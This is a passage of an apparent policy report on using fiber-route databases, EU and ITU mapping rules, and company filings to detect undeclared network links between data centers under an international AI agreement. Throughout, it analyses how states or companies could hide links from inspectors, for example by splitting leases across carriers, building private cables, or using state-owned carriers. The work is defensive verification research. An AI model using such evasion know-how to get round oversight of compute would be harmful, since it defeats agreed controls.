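The European Union's *Gigabit Infrastructure Act* (2024) is meant to make fast networks cheaper to build by letting telecom companies use existing poles and ducts (conduits). A company can only ask for space in a duct it knows about, so owners have to report what they have through a "single information point", an online service in each member state. This duty took effect on May 12, 2026, and covers public bodies, telecom operators, and companies that run gas, electricity, water and transport networks.

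Owners have to report at least three things about each piece of infrastructure:

- its georeferenced location and route
- its type and current use
- a contact point

"Georeferenced" means that the data include map coordinates, but the act sets no standard for accuracy in meters, so accuracy may vary from one member state to another. The FCC, by contrast, specified a map scale. However, European owners must report changes promptly, while American carriers had no duty to update the FCC's maps.

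The act covers ducts, pipes, manholes, cabinets, masts and poles. It excludes "cables, including dark fibre", so owners don't have to report cables, strand counts or lease holders.

Member states may also require owners to report how full their ducts are. The European Union suggests that owners could volunteer this information, along with a rough indication of where dark fiber is available. Neither would help an inspector much, because an old cable can take up as much of a duct as a modern one with many more strands, and information about available dark fiber doesn't cover fiber that is already leased.

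Only telecom operators have a right to see the data. To get it, an operator must name the area where it plans to build, and it normally gets an answer within 10 working days. It must keep the information confidential and use it only to build its own network. It can also ask to survey particular ducts on site, usually within a month. An arms control inspector would have none of these rights, so a government that wanted to share the data with inspectors would probably need a separate legal basis.

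The act allows several exceptions:

- An information point can limit or refuse access to protect network security, national security, critical infrastructure, public safety or business secrets.
- A member state can exempt critical infrastructure from reporting altogether.
- It can also exempt types of infrastructure for which reporting would cost too much. The European Union gives the example of owners who haven't yet mapped what they have.
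- Towns with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants can get up to a year's delay.

The exemption for critical infrastructure is probably the most serious for an inspector, because a government could apply it to the main routes between large data centers. Member states have to publish their reasons for exemptions based on cost, but the act doesn't explicitly require this for critical infrastructure.

#### Advance notice of construction

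The rules on planned construction are more promising. Owners have to report the location, type, start date and duration of works they expect to begin within six months. If the works need a permit, owners have to report them at least two months before applying, and the authorities can reject an operator's application if the information is missing. A new duct between two declared sites should therefore appear in the system before construction begins.

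This wouldn't reveal a new cable in an old duct. Member states can exempt small projects and those related to national security. An AI company that built a duct only for its own use might not have to report it either, because the act takes its definition of a telecom operator from a law mainly about public networks.

The act does require companies to disclose one kind of private contract. When an operator reaches an agreement with a company that leases or manages land for telecom equipment, both must report the agreement and its price to the national regulator. A similar rule for dark fiber could reveal who holds leases.

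### The ITU's world map

The United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU) maintains a map of land networks around the world. The map shows fiber and microwave links and whether each is operational, under construction or planned. Its main purpose is to help countries find places without good internet connections.

The ITU set out its method in March 2013, after a trial in which it drew the networks of 19 operators in 13 countries from public information alone. These came to 186,658 route kilometers. The full method has four steps:

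1. The ITU sends operators a formal request for information about their networks.
2. Researchers look for more in annual reports, company websites and conference presentations. On average, 25–40% of the data is easy to find in public, but the share ranges from nearly everything in some countries to nothing in others.
3. They trace the networks with mapping software, drawing routes as "lines of best fit" between nodes (the points where links meet or end).
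4. Operators check the result and say what the ITU may publish.

The lines can be some distance from the cables. Suppose the ITU drew a straight line between two nodes 100 km apart and the real cable was 20% longer, like the typical InterTubes conduit. The cable could then be as far as 33 km from the line:

√(60² − 50²) ≈ 33 km

Where several operators use the same route, the ITU draws their lines side by side, a set distance apart, so that readers can see each one. Two parallel lines on the map may therefore represent cables in the same trench.

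The ITU also set out to collect the number of fibers in each cable. It leaves these counts off its public map, along with the capacity of each link and the exact coordinates of nodes, but its 2013 plan allowed for giving expert organizations more detail than the public. It would be worthwhile for an inspectorate to request similar access, though the ITU has fiber counts only where an operator supplied or published them.

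The main weakness for verification is that operators control what the ITU records. The ITU asks them only for details they are comfortable sharing and leaves out anything they consider confidential. It also considers only operators able to validate maps of their own networks, although a regulator may step in if an operator doesn't respond. This is a reasonable way to get voluntary cooperation, but an operator that wanted to hide a link could leave it out.

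### Africa's open map

Africa has an unusually open fiber map, AfTerFibre, which anyone can download and reuse. According to the Network Startup Resource Center's *African Undersea and Terrestrial Fibre Optic Cables*, the map's makers trace pictures of networks from operators' websites, development reports and personal contacts. Song (2025), in *Introducing the Open Fibre Data Standard*, estimates that the map is "probably about 70% complete" after ten years of work and says many of its networks need updating. The 70% must be an informed guess, because nobody has a full list of African cables to compare the map with.

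Africa Bandwidth Maps, which sells a competing map, reports that more than 18,500 km of new routes enter service across Africa every three months. At that rate, a map that is complete today would be missing about 74,000 km of routes in a year if it were not updated.

Some African carriers' maps include fiber that belongs to others. WIOCC, a wholesale carrier, had a network of 75,000 km in 2024, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps' *Africa Telecom Transmission Network Map 2024* (2024). The network consists of the national networks of WIOCC's shareholders in ten countries and networks leased from partners in other countries. An inspector could infer that WIOCC holds leases in those countries, but not how many strands it leases or on which cables.

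#### A common format for fiber data

The World Bank, the ITU, the Internet Society and several other organizations are promoting a common format for data on land cables, the Open Fibre Data Standard. The standard's *Schema reference* includes more of what an inspector needs than most commercial products do. A publisher can record each cable section's route, strand count and capacity, the company that owns the fiber, and the companies that run equipment on it. The publisher can also give the dataset's accuracy in meters and the date of collection.

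The field for companies that run equipment could be particularly useful because a carrier could list its dark fiber customers there, but the format has no field for each company's share of the strands. Its contracts section covers only agreements between the public and private sectors to develop a network, so a lease between two private companies wouldn't belong there.

Nearly all these fields are optional, and a cable section needs only an identifier. A country could therefore adopt the standard and still collect little more than where cables run. For an agreement on AI sites, negotiators could make the existing fields compulsory and add the number of strands each company holds and the date its right to use them ends.

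*Communication Authority Pushes for National Fiber Map to Cut Wasteful Spending* (Sama, 2026) reports that Kenya's telecom regulator met operators in March 2026 to discuss a national fiber database. Operators had reported their networks inconsistently, and public money had paid for new fiber along routes that already had cables. The regulator proposed starting with a few non-sensitive fields, which it hadn't yet chosen, and giving access only to people who need the data. Operators worried about competition would probably resist providing strand counts and customers' names.

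### FiberLocator and TeleGeography

FiberLocator calls itself a global platform. Its May 2026 announcement mentions growing demand in the United States, Latin America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but not in Asia. An undated description for International Telecoms Week, a trade fair, lists only "a selection of International fiber maps". Coverage outside the United States depends partly on which carriers choose to join. Telxius (2026), for example, added its network in the Americas and Europe.

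TeleGeography, a research company best known for its map of undersea cables, has a wider reach but is less useful for land routes. Its *Transport Networks Research Service* profiles 455 carriers and more than 650 cables. The service lists carriers' networks and the cities they serve, but the maps TeleGeography advertises with it show undersea cables and bandwidth. The company also licenses map data on undersea cables, cloud regions, internet exchanges and data centers, but doesn't list land routes among these datasets.

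An inspector could still use TeleGeography's data to study the path between two sites separated by sea. The undersea dataset lists each cable's owners and landing points, so the inspector would know whom to question about that part of the path. The inspector would need another source for the land sections at each end.

### Mapping law in China

In China, foreigners could be breaking the law if they map fiber routes without government approval. Article 8 of the Surveying and Mapping Law requires foreign organizations and individuals to have that approval to survey or map in the country, according to the English text in a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

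The law defines these activities broadly. CTILS's *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations* quotes a definition that includes collecting and describing the position and attributes of "man-made surface facilities", and processing the resulting data. The amplifier huts, manhole covers and poles along a cable's route are probably surface facilities, though a buried cable may not be, so an inspector who recorded their coordinates without permission might break the law.

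Companies that make maps in China also need an official qualification certificate, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Fortune (2015) reported that new rules required online map providers to keep their servers in China and barred them from displaying or storing prohibited data. Officials could regularly inspect the data for errors and leaks. A foreign vendor of fiber maps would presumably have to accept these conditions to offer the same product there.

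Outsiders can't easily tell how these rules apply to fiber routes. In 2025 China's Ministry of Natural Resources issued guidelines for deciding which geographic data count as "important" or "core", but MLex (2025) reported that the ministry sent them directly to companies instead of publishing them. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Planning and Natural Resources lists even basic topographic maps and elevation models of the city as state secrets, though satellite images are unclassified.

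An inspector should therefore expect to get Chinese route data from the government, under terms written into the agreement. In the United States, an inspector could buy a database and check the government's answers against it, but this would be much harder in China.

### State-owned carriers in China and the Gulf

The governments of China and most of the Gulf states control their countries' largest carriers, which makes it harder to establish who leases fiber to whom. When an American AI company leases strands from a carrier, each keeps a copy of the contract, and they have different owners and auditors, so an inspector can ask both and compare their answers. A government that owns the carrier and also controls the AI site can tell the carrier to provide the strands, so there might be no lease, price or payment for an inspector to find.

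In that case, an inspector who asked a carrier to name its lease holders could get an accurate list that omitted the site. It would be better to ask who uses each group of strands and who controls the equipment at each end.

Infrastructure sharing complicates this in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and 13 other national bodies issued a plan for carriers to build and share more infrastructure, including with other industries. The 13 include the national railway company and the commission that manages state-owned companies. An inspector might therefore need records from railways and other industries as well as carriers.

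State ownership could also help an honest government, which could order its carriers to report their routes and strand counts without the long dispute over costs that the FCC had with American companies. But the inspector would have less independent evidence that the reports were complete. Foreign cloud companies with sites in the Gulf are one possible check, since they would have their own copies of any contracts with state-owned carriers.

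The ITU's map is a possible starting point for routes in the Gulf, which the ITU includes in its Arab region. But according to the ITU's *Validation Procedure*, the public map for that region includes only information that has passed validation and been cleared for release. An inspector could use it to see which routes the carriers acknowledge, but not whether they had left any out.

### Could researchers repeat InterTubes elsewhere?

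Durairajan and colleagues, who built the InterTubes map, wrote that their work "can be repeated by anyone for every other region of the world" if similar source materials are available. That condition is hard to meet, because the researchers relied heavily on American public records. Right-of-way laws differ between states but are public, so they could work out which offices might have the documents. Someone repeating the project abroad would have to learn each country's laws and offices, often in another language.

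The first step, collecting carriers' own maps, is possible in many places. Song gives examples from South Africa, Turkey, Ukraine and Canada. Telecom Ramblings has separate pages of links for American long-haul and regional networks but only one for Asia, Australia and the Pacific, because it divides the world by how many maps are available. As an English-language site, it may miss some Asian maps. AfTerFibre shows that people can build a useful map from this kind of material, but its description doesn't mention a systematic check against public records like the one in the InterTubes study.

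The claim that anyone can make a fiber map from public documents is probably right for parts of Europe and other places with good public archives, although researchers couldn't use the confidential data at the EU's information points. The claim is too optimistic for China, where not everyone can legally make such a map even if the documents exist.

### Comparison by region

The table compares the main sources for each region. None of the official mapping systems it covers requires carriers to report who leases individual strands, so an agreement would have to create that record.

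| Region | Route geometry | Strand count | Lease holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Commercial databases, with unknown gaps | In some grant reports and announcements, rarely in databases | Occasionally in announcements and court files |
| European Union | Ducts and poles, visible only to operators and with security exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Africa | Open map, about 70% complete by Song's estimate | Optional in the new data format | Format can name companies that run equipment, but not their share of the strands |
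| China | Foreigners need approval to make maps | Would probably have to come from the government | Would probably have to come from the government, and some users may have no lease |
| Gulf states | ITU map, limited to cleared data | Not in the ITU's public map | Not in the ITU's public map, and some users may have no lease |

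## Searching for an unexplained link between two declared sites

Until an agreement requires carriers to report who leases their strands, an inspector would have to search existing databases, company filings and court papers. This section describes a search in the United States, which has the most material of this kind.

### What verification researchers say about links

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused far more on chips than on cables. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five don't need the consent of the suspected country: satellite and aerial imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. The other five rely on inspections or on chips that report their own location and use. None of the ten uses fiber maps, although the paper suggests that an agreement could limit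 a data center's networking as well as its computing power. The paper also acknowledges that the consent-free methods work less well when someone spreads chips over several smaller sites.

A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three use technology (security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters) and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, open-source information and suppliers' documents only as supplements, because these are too limited or too easy to get around. Route databases aren't on their list but would presumably belong with these supplements.

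Their definition of a computing cluster also makes cables less important. They count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, however the chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of trying to detect data centers. It points out that if splitting a training run across 20 sites raised the cost by 30%, a government that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford the increase.

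If inspectors knew where every chip was and what it was computing, they wouldn't need to look for cables. Searching for them matters most under a per-site cap or as a check on what owners say their chips are doing.

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that training across many sites will be almost as efficient as training at one. They see some value in checks that a government can make without cooperation, such as watching another country's investments in computing and power infrastructure, because these make it harder to get away with an incomplete declaration. Fiber is similar infrastructure, so the same argument should apply to it.

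Two projects deal with links more directly, but from inside the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data center. The design assumes that someone physically monitors the site to make sure no traffic bypasses the device. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports tests of a limit on traffic between computers, which covers only known connections.

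None of these studies appears to have tested a route database, so how well one would work has to be inferred from what the databases contain.

### The search, step by step

Suppose an agreement caps each site at 100,000 chips. One company has declared two sites 300 miles apart with 80,000 chips each, and says they serve different regions and exchange only nightly backups. An inspector wants to know whether any fiber between the sites contradicts the company's account.

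The inspector begins by plotting both sites on the map, using the coordinates in the declaration. This needs care, because an error of half a mile can put the wrong carriers next to a site. The inspector can check the declaration against Transect's separate layer of about 3,000 North American data centers, which can include each one's owner, operator, floor area and power. One building sometimes appears there as several points because it changed its name or the owner built it in phases. Plotting doesn't answer any of the inspector's four questions about a link (whether a path exists, how many strands serve the sites, who holds them, and what for).

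Next, the inspector lists every carrier with a line within about a mile of each site and marks those whose laterals reach the building. If seven carriers are near one site and three have mapped laterals, the other four should stay on the list, because some carriers have no maps of their own laterals to give to a vendor.

The inspector then tries to trace a continuous route. A typical route would consist of a lateral, a metro cable, a long-haul cable, another metro cable and another lateral. These five pieces meet at four joints, and the map doesn't show whether anyone has connected the strands there. If each joint had an 80% chance of being connected, independently of the others, the whole path would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴). Checking the joints first makes sense, for example by looking for buildings where both carriers have equipment.

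The inspector can use the ownership fields to identify which companies to question about this path. If one carrier owns the long-haul piece and another holds it under an IRU, the inspector should write to both. The fields probably won't name the company that owns the AI sites, because they don't normally list customers who lease strands.

Comparing successive editions of a database could reveal new cables, but only if the inspector has been saving dated copies. If a product doesn't allow exports, the inspector would have to save screenshots of the map around each site.

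A new line on the map may be an old cable that the vendor has just learned about, which probably explains most of LandGate's recent growth. The inspector should therefore look for a construction permit before treating a new line as a new cable.

The last step is to search company filings, press releases, grant reports and court records for the site owner's name together with each carrier's. This step is the most likely to connect a user with particular strands, but more often it will identify only a customer or only a route.

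| Step | Does a path exist? | How many strands? | Who holds them? | What for? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plot the sites | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| List the laterals | Possible ends of a path | No answer | Carriers only | No answer |
| Trace a route | Probable, if the joints are real | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Read the ownership fields | No answer | Rarely | Owner, operator, sometimes an IRU holder | At most, whether the line is lit or dark |
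| Compare editions | Rough date of a new line | No answer | No answer | A hint from the timing |
| Search filings | Sometimes confirms a route | Occasionally | Occasionally | Occasionally, in the company's own words |

A few days of this work would probably give the inspector a good idea of the possible paths and the carriers along them. It would rarely show how many strands a particular user has, and would almost never show reliably what those strands carry.

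### Three kinds of link

How much the inspector finds depends heavily on how the owner got the strands.

#### A newly built route

A newly built link is the easiest to find, since construction involves permits, crews and usually several landowners. A carrier that wants other customers often announces the route too. Zayo published the end cities of its new routes in April 2026, at least eight months before it expected to finish the first one.

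The route may then appear in a database as "under development", though the carrier might not send its data until the cable is ready to sell. If the site owner builds the cable for its own use, permits may be the only public record.

#### Strands under an IRU in an existing cable

An IRU may require no digging except for laterals. The cable is already on the map, and granting an AI company 200 of its strands probably wouldn't change how it appears.

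If the deal is large enough to matter, the seller's accounts will include it in a total. The annual report covering a deal signed in January would come out about 14 months later. A press release could come much sooner, but the parties might never issue one, or might leave out the routes, as Zayo did for Nvidia's leases on existing cables.

#### A path assembled from several carriers' strands

Suppose the company leases 24 strands from one carrier for the first 100 miles, 12 from a second for the next 150, and 48 from a third for the last 50. It leases 84 strands in total, but at most 12 run the full 300 miles. A database may show all three cables correctly without showing that one customer uses them together.

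The carriers' answers could be misleading even if they were all honest. The carrier in the middle leases strands between two towns, neither near a declared site. If the inspector asked whether it links the two sites, it could truthfully say no. The inspector should instead ask each carrier for everything it leases to the company in the region, then check whether the leases together connect the sites.

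The joints between one carrier's strands and the next are also worth investigating. Technicians usually make these connections in a building or an equipment hut, and the carrier or building operator normally keeps a record of the work.

The table shows where each kind of link could appear and how long it might take.

| Source | New route | IRU in an existing cable | Several carriers' strands | Typical delay |
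| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction permits | Likely | Only for new laterals | Only for new laterals or connections | Often none, since permits come before digging |
| Route database | Likely for a carrier's cable, uncertain for a private one | The cable, but rarely its new user | The separate cables, but not the whole path | Two or three months after the vendor gets the data, sometimes longer |
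| Press releases | Common if the carrier has strands to sell | Sometimes, often without the route | Rarely the whole path | From years before completion to never |
| Grant reports | Route and strand count, if public money paid for it | Sometimes | Only the funded part | Up to six months between reports |
| Company accounts | Part of a total | Part of a total | Parts of several companies' totals | Up to about 14 months in an annual report |
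| Court files | Only after a dispute | Only after a dispute | Only after a dispute | Often years |

Sources such as permits, press releases and database lines marked "under development" could warn an inspector before the link is in use, but they work best for new routes. For strands in existing cables, the inspector would need an announcement or the power to demand contracts.

### Fifty sites and 1,225 pairs

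So far the inspector has started with one suspicious pair of sites. An agreement would involve many more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the 50 largest data centers as an example of how few sites inspectors might need to monitor if things go well. Fifty sites form 1,225 pairs:

50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225

According to the same source, inspectors will more likely have to monitor much more computing power, especially over time. With 500 sites, there would be 124,750 pairs.

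Most pairs of sites near cities will have some mapped path between them. One reason is that data centers tend to be built where the fiber already is. Harack and colleagues mention Northern Virginia, where companies have concentrated data centers partly for its connections to the internet backbone. Two sites there may have dozens of possible paths.

Suppose that five of the 1,225 pairs have a link that their owners use for undeclared training, and that a database shows a path for 1,100 pairs, including all five. An inspector who picks a pair at random has a 1 in 245 chance of picking one of the five. Picking only from pairs with a mapped path barely raises that chance, to 1 in 220.

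Knowing who controls the sites helps much more. If ten companies have five sites each, only 100 pairs have a single owner:

10 × (5 × 4 ÷ 2) = 100

If the five linked pairs are among the 100, each pair has a 1 in 20 chance of being linked, before anyone has looked at a cable. The work falls by the same factor. At two days per pair, one person would need about ten years to investigate 1,100 pairs and less than one year to investigate 100.

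However, the company that uses the chips may not own the building. An AI developer can rent computing power from several cloud companies, and a search limited to sites with the same owner would miss links between those companies' sites. Inspectors would need to know each site's main users as well as its owner, and some sites would then belong to several groups.

A minimum strand count would be a less reliable filter. Two sites could train a very large model over eight strands, while many companies hold hundreds of spare ones. If inspectors looked only at holdings of 100 strands or more, they would miss a small link used for training and investigate many large ones that were mostly dark.

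False alarms would matter less if inspectors used the findings only to decide what to ask. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses: ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive monitoring in a narrow area, demand a temporary pause of the chips, and finally impose partial penalties. A mapped path between two sites with the same owner would justify asking for clarification but would be a poor basis for any of the later steps.

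### Microsoft's sites before November 2025

Microsoft's link between Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Atlanta is a good test of the search because the company confirmed on November 12, 2025 that the link existed. The test is how much an inspector could have found out in October 2025, the month before, if an agreement had been in force and Microsoft had declared both sites.

An inspector could easily have found a physical path between Chicago and Atlanta, since carriers have long had cables into both cities and likely routes run through Indianapolis, Louisville and Nashville. Choosing among the possible paths would have been difficult, because three plausible conduits on each of five stretches would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

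The best clue to who held the strands was Lumen's 2024 deal with Microsoft, which the companies announced without disclosing routes or strand counts. The older fiber Microsoft reused for its network wouldn't have shown up as a new line or a recent lease.

In 2024, analysts at SemiAnalysis had described training across several data centers, so an inspector could reasonably have asked Microsoft whether it planned to use the link for this. In October 2025, the inspector could have sent Microsoft and Lumen a well-informed letter, but probably couldn't have shown that the two sites were working together.

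A database might have done better than this if it had listed some of Microsoft's new cables while they were under construction. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of database editions from before and after the announcement. A vendor with an archive could cheaply compare them for the area between the two sites, but Microsoft would have to reveal the real route, at least in confidence, for anyone to check the result against it.

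The announcement settled whether a link existed and roughly what it was for, but not where it ran. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the sites about 700 miles apart and reports that the fiber routes are as straight as feasible. It names no carrier or route. Even a fairly straight route leaves a large area to search. If the cable is 10% longer than a 700-mile straight line, it could be as far as 160 miles from that line at the midpoint:

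√(385² − 350²) ≈ 160 miles

A band that wide on both sides of the line would include Evansville, Louisville and Cincinnati.

Accounts also differ on how the sites divide their work. Microsoft says they can take part in the same training run. According to Data Center Frontier, pre-training (the first and usually largest stage) typically stays at one site, while other stages, such as reinforcement learning and generating artificial data, can run elsewhere. Microsoft's own account probably deserves more weight, particularly because GPT-5 helped write parts of the Data Center Frontier article. The difference would matter under an agreement that limited only pre-training, because a link used only for other stages might be legal.

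This case is also easier than most because Microsoft wanted customers to know about its network. Without the announcement, an inspector might still have to choose among the 243 combinations.

### For and against using the databases

Route databases are cheap. One American government customer agreed to pay GeoTel at most about $29,000 a year, less than the cost of employing one inspector. An inspector could also use them without the site owner's consent, before deciding whether to ask for access and without revealing which sites looked suspicious. The databases would belong with customs data and financial records in the scheme of Wasil and colleagues.

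The databases would also help inspectors ask more specific questions. A site operator can easily say no when asked about undeclared links, but would find it harder to be vague when asked which of the three carriers with laterals at the north fence connect the site to its sister site, and with how many strands. The databases could help most with new construction, especially if inspectors check new lines against permits.

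Weak sources can also strengthen better ones. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data center built underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies can do that work, and their employees might report it. Similarly, a company that built a private cable to stay off commercial maps would still need contractors, any of whom could report it.

The main danger is that an inspector will take a blank map as evidence that no link exists. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a private cable between two sites, and that the database includes 20% of such cables. If the map shows nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%:

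(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

If the database included 95% of private cables, the same blank map would reduce the chance to about 0.6%, which would reassure an inspector. Nobody has published the true coverage, so an inspector can't tell which estimate is closer. Coverage is probably lowest for cables that companies build for themselves, which are among the links an inspector would most want to find.

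A detailed map can mislead too. If the database shows four carriers' cables between the sites but omits the owner's private one, the inspector may spend months questioning four carriers that have nothing to report. The investigation would then look thorough and appear to have cleared the owner.

Transect covers only the 48 contiguous states, and the other products also describe American networks best. An inspectorate that relied on them would examine American sites more closely than Chinese ones, which would probably suit China but not the United States.

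On balance, the databases are worth buying for an inspectorate that wants help deciding which carriers to question, because the price is low and even a few good leads would justify it. But the agreement should state that the lack of a mapped cable between two sites doesn't count in an owner's favor, at least until someone has measured how many private cables the map includes. Without that provision, the databases could do more harm than having no map.

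### Facts that would turn a lead into evidence

To go beyond a possible path, an inspector would need information that carriers and site owners have but rarely publish:

| Added fact | Who has it | What it would establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every cable that enters each building, with its strand count | Site operator | The most strands that could serve the site |
| Strand assignments, including the connections at each joint | Carriers | Whether particular strands run all the way |
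| Holder of each strand and the date the right ends | Carriers and their customers | Who controls the path, and for how long |
| Equipment at each end and the capacity in use | Whoever lights the fiber | How much the link can carry now |
| Traffic over time | Site operator, or a monitoring device | Whether the use matches the declaration |

Records of strand assignments and lease holders would help an inspector most. Suppose carriers' records show that 12 strands run without a break between the two sites in the earlier example, and that the sites' owner holds them until 2045. If equipment records also show that all six fiber pairs are lit, the link can carry about 300 terabits per second, far more than nightly backups are likely to need. That would contradict the declaration and justify an inspection, although the owner might still have an innocent explanation, such as a large transfer of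 stored data.

Traffic measurements could help show what the link is for. Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared training with ordinary use on two computers with two Nvidia chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes. Exchanging updates only once every 500 training steps reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still appeared as regular spikes. The test used only four chips, far fewer than 160,000, and video, backups and model copies would make traffic between real sites harder to interpret.

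An agreement could also limit the traffic directly. Harack and colleagues discuss dividing a data center into groups of a few dozen chips, each with a single slow connection to everything else. They cite a calculation that the connection might have to be as slow as 1 megabit per second to make large training runs impractical. A site with 100,000 chips in groups of 50 would have 2,000 groups, with a combined bandwidth of 2 gigabits per second. One fiber pair can carry about 25,000 times as much, so a single forgotten pair could defeat the limit if connected directly to the chips.

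The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed has to cover every link that leaves the site, so someone must check that the operator's list of links is complete. Route data could be most useful to the technical proposals for this check. An inspector could compare the operator's list with the laterals in several commercial databases and in local permits. If a map shows a fourth cable where the operator has listed three, the inspector can ask to see where the fourth ends. Even if all the lists agree, someone should still walk around the building and count the cables, because a cable could be missing from all of them.
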